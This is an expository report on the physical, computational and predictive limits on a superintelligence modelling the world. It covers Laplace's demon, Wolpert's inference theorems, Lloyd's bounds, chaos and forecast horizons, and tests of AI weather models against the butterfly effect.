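# Could a superintelligence model the whole world? Limits from energy, sensors, hardware and prediction

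## What it means to model the whole world

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant. If it could also analyze all those data, he wrote, one formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atoms, and "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. The same idea is behind the question of whether a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms large groups of human experts at almost every cognitive task, could observe and compute enough to foresee nearly everything. The answer depends on quantities that people can estimate, such as how many measurements and calculations the system would need, how much electricity it would use and how many years it would take to build.

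Laplace wrote that human minds would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, and that the best they had managed was astronomy. His example was Halley's comet. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759, a few weeks later than it did. Clairaut's problem involved a handful of bodies, so a couple of dozen numbers described it. Laplace thought a molecule of air follows a path just as regular as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes it look different. Probability, the real subject of his essay, was his way of dealing with that ignorance. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence therefore calls the demon a straw man in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026). He says perfect prediction requires laws, data and computation, and points out that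 any of them can run short.

Philosophers and scientists have since found more problems with the idea. *Strong Determinism* (2022) makes the small correction that the demon needs to know velocities as well as positions. Its larger point is that even if the laws of nature fix everything, someone could use them to predict an election only if they already knew the exact microscopic state of the universe. *Laplace's Demon* (2014) collects the objections from chaos, quantum randomness and the theory of computation, which Laplace could not have known about.

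Writers on superintelligence still invoke Laplace's demon, though Laplace devised it for a different argument. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) connect it with a common assumption that a superintelligence's power would have practically no bounds. If the world is as regular as Laplace suggested, a clever enough agent should be able to exploit that regularity in any field. They reject the assumption, mainly because small measurement errors in chaotic systems grow until the forecast is worthless. *ASI as the New God* (2024) explicitly compares a superintelligence to the demon and describes the superintelligence's access to data as "constructed omniscience". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, once wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, a claim the blogger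 titotal later examined. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the system would learn how apples fall without learning the location of any apple outside the camera's view.

### Four different abilities

A system's state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. Observing a system means measuring its present state. Simulating it means computing, step by step, how that state changes. Predicting means giving the outcome, or the odds of each possible outcome, in advance. Controlling means making a wanted outcome happen. People often talk as if having one of these abilities meant having them all.

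Measuring, simulating, predicting and controlling a system are separate abilities, and a person or machine can have one without the others. Seismologists record ground shaking all over the planet but cannot predict when the next large earthquake will happen. A climate model can simulate a realistic hurricane season made up of storms that will never form. Insurers estimate the number of car crashes next year fairly well without simulating individual drivers. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them, and Laplace's demon likewise observes the world without controlling it. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting anything.

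A forecaster can fail in more than one way. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) divide the demon's abilities into unlimited computing, knowledge of the true laws and perfect observation, then imagine apprentices who lack some of them. The Senior Apprentice has the computing and the laws, but her measurements are slightly imprecise. She can't predict the exact outcome of a chaotic process, but she can still give correct odds. The Freshman Apprentice has imprecise measurements and a slightly wrong law, and he does much worse.

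Their example is a pond of fish, with the population *r* measured as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman takes next week's value to be 4*r*(1 − *r*). The true law differs slightly, and his forecast for a single week is never off by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 nearby starting values through both laws. After four weeks the two resulting sets of odds still overlapped fairly well. After eight they had almost nothing in common, and the Freshman was giving high odds to things that did not happen. Better instruments alone, then, will not correct the errors that come from a slightly wrong law. One toy equation can't prove that every imperfect model fails this badly, and weather services, whose models are all imperfect, publish useful odds of rain several days ahead.

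Lawrence argued in *Living Together* (2017) that prediction is fundamental to planning, which seems right. A planner needs a world model, an internal representation it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The model need not cover everything. *The Structure of Opacity* uses the example of a subway map, which is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens but useless for finding the hills. One simplified description of a system may be enough to predict its averages and another to control it, though perhaps none will predict its exact microscopic future.

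### What a superintelligence is, and what limits it

The definition at the start follows *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in June. The paper illustrates it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of person-years of work. A superintelligence reliably beats them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they cannot first build a superintelligence and give it the problem. The definition compares a system with people, so a system could meet it while knowing nothing about most of what is going on in the world.

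Genewein and colleagues write that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and they set out six kinds of limit in a table, starting with fundamental physics. No signal travels faster than light, which needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit. Bremermann's limit caps the speed of computation, and the Bekenstein bound caps the information that fits in a given space with a given energy. Some of these limits are extremely high. Bremermann's limit allows roughly 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter, more than 10^30 times what any existing chip achieves, so engineers will meet other obstacles long before they reach it.

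Real time is a more practical limit. When no simulation is precise enough to replace an experiment, someone has to run the experiment and wait. Genewein and colleagues give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples. If a treatment for ageing shows its effect after ten years, even a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person has to wait ten years, unless it finds a reliable earlier sign. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot be made with finite space and energy.

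Then there is plain ignorance. Nobody measures everything, and every instrument has finite precision, which limits control as well as prediction.

The remaining two limits concern computation. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and for some problems the work needed for an exact solution appears to grow extremely fast. This is probably the least settled part of the table. Many of the bounds describe the worst case, and approximate methods often get good results with far less work. Other bounds rest on unproven conjectures, which AI systems have begun to challenge. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain logical puzzles need time that grows exponentially with their size.

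Logic sets firmer limits, which apply to any computer, however fast. They include Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, the fact that no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) applies similar reasoning to Laplace's demon, an imagined being that can predict everything. If the demon is asked in the morning, "At noon, will you be thinking something other than 'yes' in reply to this question?", it cannot answer correctly: if it is thinking "yes" at noon, the right answer was no, and if it is thinking "no", the right answer was yes. Adding a second demon to predict the first does not help, because there is also a question that the pair cannot answer correctly. No predictor can therefore be right about everything, including itself, but this matters very little for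 a system that only forecasts harvests or elections.

Genewein and colleagues write that the limits in the table do not easily show whether a superintelligence could perform a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. In their example, provably perfect chess would require searching a tree of moves too large even for very advanced computers, yet programs play superbly with modest computing power by approximating. A useful negative result would have to show both that a task is hard and that no good approximation exists. Theorists know much less about the limits of approximation, and for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation is may be to find it and run it. Genewein and colleagues recommend measurement first, with theory in support.

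Readers have interpreted this modesty differently. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, takes the DeepMind researchers' warning that nanobots and Dyson spheres (structures that would capture a star's energy) are far from certain as a hint that they consider such things quite possible. One reader who answered *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong objected to mixing the question of whether an AI could be omniscient with the question of whether it could far surpass humans. The reader argued that an AI system matching ten trillion unusually smart people, each working at a hundred times human speed, would not be omniscient but would still leave humanity far behind. That seems correct. Human abilities fall so far short of omniscience that proving omniscience impossible does little to establish how capable a machine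 might become.

### The units

Placing a task within that range requires numbers, often very large ones, so this report compares them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A jet airliner, for example, is about two orders of magnitude faster than a person on foot. The figures below are rounded accordingly.

| Unit | What it measures | Small example | Large example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | One yes-or-no answer | A page of text: about 2 × 10^4 bits | A one-terabyte drive: 8 × 10^12 bits |
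| FLOP | One arithmetic step, such as a multiplication | A person with a pencil: one every ten seconds or so | A data-centre AI chip: about 10^15 per second |
| Joule | Energy | Lifting a small apple one metre: 1 joule | A full phone battery: about 5 × 10^4 joules |
| Watt | One joule per second | A person at rest: about 100 watts | A large power station: about 10^9 watts |

At these rates, the chip does as much arithmetic in one second as the person with the pencil would do in about 300 million years. FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations per second, and FLOP/J is the number per joule of energy. A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on a thousand watts does 10^12 FLOP/J.

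Clairaut needed two dozen numbers for his comet, but describing even a litre of Laplace's air takes far more. A litre holds about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and each needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. At 32 bits a number, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^24 bits, enough to fill some 600 billion one-terabyte drives.

Rough figures are enough for most of this report. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued, a compute shortfall of two orders of magnitude would last two years. Closing a shortfall of twenty would require the same growth for twenty years, so it can't be treated as a short delay.

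### From a claim to an estimate

Anyone can check a claim about a world-modelling AI in eight steps. The order matters because more sensors won't help predict an event that is impossible to forecast. An invented example is the claim that an AI system could predict the temperature of every room in a city of a million homes.

1. Fix the target: which quantities, in how much detail, and which of the four abilities. With five rooms to a home and one temperature to a room, the state is 5 million numbers.
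2. Find the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than knowing the long-run averages. People open windows on impulse, so suppose it is a few hours, and ask for one hour.
3. Count the sensors. One thermometer in each room makes 5 million.
4. Count the operations. Sixty one-minute steps, at 100 FLOP per room per step, come to 3 × 10^10 FLOP.
5. Subtract what approximation saves. Rooms in one home resemble each other, so a model trained on past readings might manage with one thermometer per home, or a million in all.
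6. Convert to energy. At 10^12 FLOP/J even the full calculation takes 0.03 joules, the energy that lifts the apple three centimetres.
7. Add construction time. A fitter who installs 50 thermometers a day needs 20,000 working days for a million of them, and a hundred fitters need 200.
8. Judge the claim about danger by asking which ability the harm requires. A burglar looking for empty homes wants the present readings and has no use for the forecast. Someone who wants to freeze the city needs control of the boilers, which no thermometer provides.

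A model that tracks one temperature per room needs almost no computing, so the main limit is the work of installing the sensors. If the model had to track every air current in each room, computing would become the most demanding part.

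## Choosing what to model and in how much detail

Modeling the imagined city took few resources because the claim involved only one temperature per room. Four choices determine the resources any model needs: how much of the world it covers (scope), the size of the smallest thing it tracks (resolution), how far ahead it runs (time span) and how wrong an answer can be before it stops being useful (tolerated error).

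Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes of air called grid cells. Doubling the area covered doubles the number of cells. Halving the width of every cell in both horizontal directions quadruples the number, and halving the height as well multiplies it by eight. A ten-day forecast takes twice as many steps as a five-day one but no more memory, because the computer can overwrite each state with the next. The amount of error allowed affects the computing resources needed less directly. Storing a temperature to one more decimal place takes only three or four extra bits, but making that digit accurate usually requires smaller cells and better measurements.

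In the physicist David Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, a forecaster specifies a system, a future time and how precise the answer must be. The starting state is also known only to finite precision, because a measurement narrows it to a range of possible states. The measurement is precise enough if every state in that range leads to the same answer. Otherwise, no computer can pick the right answer, however fast it is, and the forecaster needs better instruments or a coarser question, such as whether rain will fall somewhere in the county rather than in one garden.

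### How many numbers describe the world

The table below counts the parts of the Earth, its air and its people. A model needs at least one number to describe each part, and several to describe most of them.

| What the model tracks | How many | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the Earth | about 10^50 | 6 × 10^24 kg, at about 4 × 10^-26 kg per atom |
| Molecules in the air | about 10^44 | 5 × 10^18 kg, at about 5 × 10^-26 kg per molecule |
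| Synapses (connections between nerve cells) in all living people | about 10^24 | 8 × 10^9 people, at about 10^14 each |
| Cells in a 1 km atmospheric grid with 100 levels | about 5 × 10^10 | 5.1 × 10^8 square km of surface, times 100 |
| People | about 8 × 10^9 | Population estimates |

We can estimate the number of molecules in the atmosphere from its pressure, which a barometer measures. At sea level, the air presses on each square metre with a force of about 10^5 newtons, the weight of roughly 10^4 kilograms. The Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so the atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10^18 kilograms. Dividing this by the average mass of an air molecule, 4.8 × 10^-26 kilograms, gives about 10^44 molecules.

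The grid divides the same air into columns one kilometre wide and one kilometre long. Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10^8 square kilometres, so there are 5.1 × 10^8 columns. With a hundred levels in each column, the grid has 5.1 × 10^10 cells, which contain about 2 × 10^33 molecules each on average. Suppose the model stores six 32-bit numbers per cell: temperature, pressure, humidity and the wind speed in three directions. The whole atmosphere then takes about 10^13 bits, slightly more than a one-terabyte drive holds. Storing six such numbers for every molecule would take more than 10^33 of those drives.

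Modeling cells instead of molecules is an example of coarse-graining, which means replacing many small details with a few summary quantities. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) defines one way of sorting possible states into groups as a coarse-graining of another if every group in the finer sorting lies entirely inside one group in the coarser sorting. For example, sorting letters by country is a coarse-graining of sorting them by street, because every street lies in one country, but it loses the detail needed to deliver them.

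The rows for synapses and for people describe the same eight billion humans at different levels of detail. One number per person, such as age, provides much of what is needed to plan schools. Predicting what a particular person will say next would take far more, and nobody knows whether 10^14 numbers per person would be enough. The synapse row is also the roughest in the table, because estimates of the number of synapses in one brain differ by up to a factor of ten.

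An exact copy of the whole Earth would need more memory than the planet could provide. Describing each atom with six 32-bit numbers takes 192 bits. Seth Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that existing quantum computers store one bit per nuclear spin. Even if every atom in a memory stored one bit, the memory would need as many atoms as 192 Earths. Rounding the numbers more coarsely would help a little, but even one bit per atom would use up the entire planet.

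### Why the world cannot contain a complete forecast of itself

A model of the whole world has to include the computer that runs it. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes an imaginary agent named Emmy who is part of the environment she is trying to understand. If Emmy modelled that environment in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail too, and her model of herself would have to be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else.

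Size alone doesn't settle whether a computer can model the universe it is part of. Programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code without storing a second copy of it from the start. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, uses a general version of this trick, known as Kleene's recursion theorem, to prove that a computer can calculate the full state of the universe around it at a chosen moment, including its own state. The proof assumes that a computer could in principle calculate everything the laws of that universe bring about, and that the universe contains a computer able to run any program, such as a laptop whose owner can keep adding memory.

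However, the laptop can finish describing a moment only after that moment has passed. Suppose that at exactly noon it finished a complete description of the world as it is at noon. Its memory would then contain a description of everything outside the laptop plus a description of that same memory, so the memory would have to be longer than itself. Finishing at eleven would lead to the same contradiction, because Wolpert's definition of simulation requires the finished result to stay in memory, where it would still be at noon. In another of his examples, a computer runs forever and works out the state of its universe at one moment after another, always completing each state after the moment has passed. Its output is an exact record of the past and is useless as a forecast.

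This result applies only to modelling the complete state, including the computer's own memory. A computer that calculates tomorrow's temperatures and leaves out its own memory does not run into the contradiction. The argument also does not apply to a computer outside the system it models. A large enough machine could in principle store the exact state of a litre of air, if someone could measure the air that precisely. Wolpert does not address whether the physics of our universe would allow a machine to simulate itself.

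### What Wolpert's limits on prediction prove

Wolpert (2007) examined what any physical device could be guaranteed to infer, regardless of its speed or the laws of nature. He defines an inference device as something that people can set up in different ways and that then gives a yes or no answer. It could be a telescope with an astronomer, or a computer running a forecast. The device infers a quantity if, for every possible value of that quantity, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does it have this value?"

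He then proves that every device faces some yes-or-no question that it cannot be sure of answering correctly. The noon question put to Laplace's demon was an informal version of such a question. The formal version starts with all the possible states of the universe in which the device's display reads "yes" at eleven o'clock, and uses the laws of physics to work out what those states will have become by next Tuesday. The device is then asked whether the universe next Tuesday will be outside that set of later states. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside the set, and if it answers "no", the universe will be outside, so either answer is wrong. The device fails even if its programmer typed in the correct answer beforehand. The proof doesn't rely on chaos or quantum randomness.

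Two further results concern devices that infer themselves or each other. The first is that no device can infer itself. The second is that two devices cannot both infer each other if people can set up each one in any way they like, regardless of how they set up the other. At least one of any two such rival forecasting machines therefore cannot guarantee its predictions of the other's conclusions. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* restates the limits for observation, control and memory as well as prediction.

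Wolpert's earlier paper on computation reaches a similar conclusion about speed. No computer, even given the present state of a system outside it, can correctly predict the future of every such system before it happens. The proof resembles the liar's paradox, with two computers that try to predict each other. It therefore assumes that the universe has room for a second computer as powerful as the first, which Wolpert thinks is true for any computer people could ever build.

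The words "any", "every" and "guarantee" are important in all these statements. Astronomers can predict eclipses years ahead without contradicting the theorems, because an eclipse is one particular kind of event. Wolpert writes that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, because people usually care about a specific set of questions. He also proves that for any single quantity there is some device that infers it, but this device is a mathematical object, and the proof does not show how to build one. The theorems give no estimate of how often a very good forecaster would be wrong, and they do not rule out a compressed model that answers the questions its users have.

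### Lloyd's universe as a computer

Lloyd's paper provides numerical limits, which Wolpert's theorems do not. Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, treats every physical system as a computer whose particles store bits and change them by interacting. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy *E* to 2*E*/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. For a kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, this is close to Bremermann's limit. Memory capacity depends on entropy, which measures how many distinct states the system could be in.

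Lloyd then applies both limits to all the matter within the distance light could have crossed since the Big Bang. With a density of about 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10^10 years, the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits. If gravity can also store information, the memory rises to about 10^120 bits, but he treats that figure as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity. His deliberately high estimate for all the computers built by about 2001 was around 10^31 operations.

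The totals are an upper limit for any computer, even one made from all the matter in the universe. Lloyd points out that they are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly, particle by particle. A machine that occupies only part of the universe therefore cannot simulate all of it exactly. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale. Lloyd cites proofs that a quantum computer can simulate a physical system using about as many parts as the system has. That is efficient, but simulating a planet this way would still take a planet-sized machine. Lloyd also considers the idea that the universe really is computing its own future, which he calls controversial, but neither limit depends on it.

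This minimum number of operations applies only to direct simulation. Most of the energy in Lloyd's total is in the mass of protons and neutrons, so most of the operations he counts represent particles moving inside ordinary matter. A harvest forecast can ignore nearly all of that motion and track only temperature, rainfall and the state of the soil. The computation needed for such a model has to be calculated separately.

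### The big world hypothesis

Some researchers have drawn practical advice from the same mismatch in size. They work in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment (as quoted in University of Edinburgh lecture slides). In a 2023 talk at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed argued that such an agent could not represent the best possible rule for choosing its actions, even with unlimited data.

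More data cannot make up for a lack of capacity, so an agent with limited capacity should not aim for a finished model. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) uses the idea of a small agent in a big world to argue for continual learning, in which the agent keeps learning for as long as it operates. A courier with a small memory does better to learn this week's roadworks and forget last week's than to memorize the street plan of every city. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) sets out a research programme based on this approach. Its agents learn from ordinary experience, without special training sets or access to the internal structure of the world, on the view that such help usually fails to scale as computing power grows.

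The hypothesis applies to many problems, but some are small enough to be exceptions. Any phone could store the numbers that Clairaut needed for his comet. Experimenters have also usually created the mismatch by explicitly limiting the agent, and that limit can be arbitrary. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) avoids arbitrary limits by treating the agent as a small machine that runs, along with its surroundings, inside a larger computation. It proves that such an agent is always constrained, whatever its capacity, and is mathematically equivalent to an agent that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many possible states.

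A constrained agent need not perform badly. The Edinburgh slides also describe a theorem by Dong and colleagues that a simple agent can still learn in a complex environment. How far it falls short of the best unlimited agent depends on its size and on the complexity of the environment. A superintelligence would presumably have a much larger capacity than today's systems.

Even AIXI, the standard mathematical ideal of an unlimited agent, has trouble modelling a world that includes itself. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. Genewein and colleagues explain that no computer can run AIXI, so it is not part of any world it considers and cannot represent itself as inside its environment. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this with agents that reason about worlds containing others like themselves, but a practical machine would still have to approximate.

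Researchers disagree about how well approximate models of the world can work. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so agents must keep updating their approximations. They call synthetic (computer-generated) training data "a big mistake". They have a commercial interest in being right, because they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. Genewein and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that future systems might produce good training data in high-fidelity simulations.

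The two sides disagree about how good a coarse-grained model of the world can be. Neither relies on an exact copy, which no computer inside the world could finish in time to use as a forecast. Much depends on whether the details omitted from a coarse-grained model cancel out. The collisions of 10^33 air molecules average out to a steady pressure, but a mutation in a single virus can occasionally start a pandemic.

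## How far ahead prediction can reach

The details a model leaves out are most likely to matter in a chaotic system, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. How far ahead a model can predict such a system depends on how small the initial error is and how fast it grows.

### The horizon formula

Let δ₀ be the error in the starting measurement. While the error is still small, it grows with time *t* roughly as

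δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

where λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. The error doubles every 0.69/λ. If Δ is the largest error a user can tolerate, the forecast is useful until δ(*t*) reaches Δ. Solving for that time gives the horizon *T*:

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Suppose errors in a wind forecast double every day, the instruments are accurate to 0.1 metres per second, and a sailor can tolerate an error of 3.2 metres per second. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for five days. A ten-day forecast would need instruments accurate to 0.003 metres per second, and a fifteen-day forecast would need 0.0001. Every extra five days multiplies the required precision by 32, which is why Heninger and Johnson say that extra precision brings only logarithmic returns. A sailor who accepts twice the error also gains only one day.

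The growth rate matters much more. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but errors in them take a few million years to double, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. A forecaster therefore needs an estimate of λ to judge how far ahead they can predict a chaotic system.

The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the correct law. The Freshman Apprentice in the fish pond example used a slightly wrong law, and such a law adds a new error at every step.

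### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works through an example with a simplified pinball machine. Three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 centimetres between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player wants to know where the ball will go.

Imagine two balls that approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance *db* apart. The disc is curved, so they hit it at slightly different angles. If a path misses the disc's centre by *b*, the ball strikes at an angle θ given by *b* = *R* sin θ. The two angles therefore differ by *d*θ = *db*/(*R* cos θ), which is at least *db*/*R*. A bounce doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions 2*d*θ apart. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

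2*L* × *db*/*R* = 5 *db*

The error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, it is at least 5^12 times larger after 12 bounces, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit the next disc in the middle while the other missed it.

The horizon formula gives the same answer, with λ equal to ln 5 per bounce. It also shows that better equipment helps the player little. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows a forecast of about three bounces, and improving that accuracy a million times, to atomic precision, adds fewer than nine bounces.

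Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, but the exact number is questionable. He relies on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing an object's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. That principle restricts heavy objects far less than single atoms. For an 80-gram steel ball, it would allow a precision of around 10^-17 metres, enough to predict about 22 bounces, although vibrating atoms in the discs would probably make the forecast fail sooner. The correction still supports his main point, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces.

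### Lorenz's argument for a finite horizon

According to the formula, a forecaster with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as anyone liked. In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. The climate physicist Tim Palmer explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds faster still. All these motions affect each other, so an error in an eddy eventually becomes an error in the storm.

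Palmer (2024) asks the reader to imagine a model that forecasts storms seven days ahead from perfect observations. Its only fault is that it treats the air inside each grid cell as uniform. The forecasters buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the cells. The model now includes smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

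7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ...) = 14 days

Even an infinitely fine grid would only double the original range. In the horizon formula, this amounts to λ increasing as the error shrinks, which cancels most of the benefit of precision. Lorenz calculated limits of about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Lorenz's 1969 argument is stronger than the one people usually associate with him. His 1963 model of chaos has only three equations and no small eddies, so a forecaster can predict it as far ahead as they like by making the starting error small enough. Palmer calls the 1969 version the "real butterfly effect".

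The real butterfly effect remains less certain than ordinary chaos. In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have this property. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, which is that its pattern of large and small eddies did not suit its equation for two-dimensional flow. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) reports evidence for the effect from atmospheric simulations and real forecasts, but finds that small errors spread quickly to large scales only on some days.

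If Lorenz was right, even very small errors could matter. Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, argue on theoretical grounds that the random motion of molecules can alter the largest eddies in a turbulent flow within the time those eddies take to turn over a few times. To remove that source of error, a forecaster would have to track the air's 10^44 molecules.

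Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that errors in large-scale patterns, rather than in small eddies, may often limit practical forecasts of regional weather. A very small percentage error in a pattern thousands of kilometres wide can degrade a forecast as much as a large error in a single cloud. A machine might therefore improve its forecasts by measuring the large patterns more accurately before trying to track small eddies.

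### Estimates for the weather

Researchers estimate how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted by running a model at least twice from almost identical starting states and timing how long the runs take to diverge. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), did this with ICON, a conventional model based on the equations of physics. They began with differences as large as today's measurement errors and reduced them in steps to a thousandth of that size. The forecast horizon grew steadily over the first tenfold reduction, then more slowly, and levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

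*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) reviews several estimates of how far ahead the weather can be predicted and adds a much longer one.

| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Calculation from an early model in which errors doubled every five days (1966) | about 14 days |
| Conventional model with ever smaller starting errors (Selz and Craig) | 12–13 days |
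| Today's starting errors cut tenfold, middle latitudes | about 15 days |
| Nearly identical runs of models fine enough to simulate storm clouds | 17 days in middle latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Average of many forecasts | up to about 23 days |
| AI model with starting states fitted to the known outcome (Vonich and Hakim) | 27.5 to 33 days |

The figures differ partly because researchers set different limits on how much error a usable forecast can have. Selz and Craig set the limit where the differences between runs reached a quarter of their eventual size. A lower limit would give a shorter horizon from the same runs.

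Apart from the last row, the estimates suggest that much better instruments could add several days to detailed forecasts, and perhaps a week or more in some places. They give no reason to expect a forecast of next year's storms. Selz and Craig add that the butterfly effect becomes the main source of error only when starting errors fall below about a tenth of their present size. Today's forecasts can therefore still get the full benefit of better measurements.

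### Did AI break the two-week limit?

The last row comes from an experiment with GraphCast, an AI weather model. Such models learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one, and they use a tiny fraction of the usual computing power. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the mismatch. They repeated this many times, matching progressively longer stretches of weather.

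The adjusted starting states cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and each of the 732 forecasts improved by at least 77 percent. In a smaller set of 61 cases, calculated with more decimal places, the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days and detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so the adjusted states were plausible descriptions of the real atmosphere.

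This method was meant to show that some starting state leads to a good 30-day forecast. Nobody can use it to forecast next month, because it requires next month's weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim took the existence of such a starting state as a sign that errors in small eddies might affect large patterns only weakly, which would make the atmosphere more predictable than Lorenz thought.

The first study already gave a reason for doubt. When another AI model, Pangu-Weather, started from the adjusted states, its error fell by at most 21 percent, on day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast on the same day. Some of the adjustment must have been making up for GraphCast's own faults.

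The follow-up study casts more doubt on the 30-day figure. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting states. A correction of about 90,000 numbers, roughly a quarter of one percent of the model, also cut the ten-day error by 86 percent. Since changing either the starting state or the model can produce the same improvement, the improvement alone can't show which was wrong.

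Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. Under this rule, the new starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent instead of 79, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather's forecasts rose from 14 percent to 21. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit. "Where does meaningful shadowing end and overfitting begin?" they ask. Shadowing means following the real weather closely, and overfitting means matching one particular record without learning anything general. Until someone answers that question, the conventional estimates seem the safer guide.

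### AI models without butterflies

GraphCast may also be a poor tool for testing Lorenz's argument. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that tiny errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. In 2026 they repeated the test with six AI models, including GraphCast, running each model five times with starting differences a thousandth of the usual size. In the most detailed version of ICON, a physics-based model, the variation in wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining.

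None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour consistently. Some showed no fast error growth, as though better measurements could extend a forecast forever. Others did show it, but it came from rounding errors and other computational noise spread evenly over the map. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. These also had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors, although their errors did spread realistically to larger scales.

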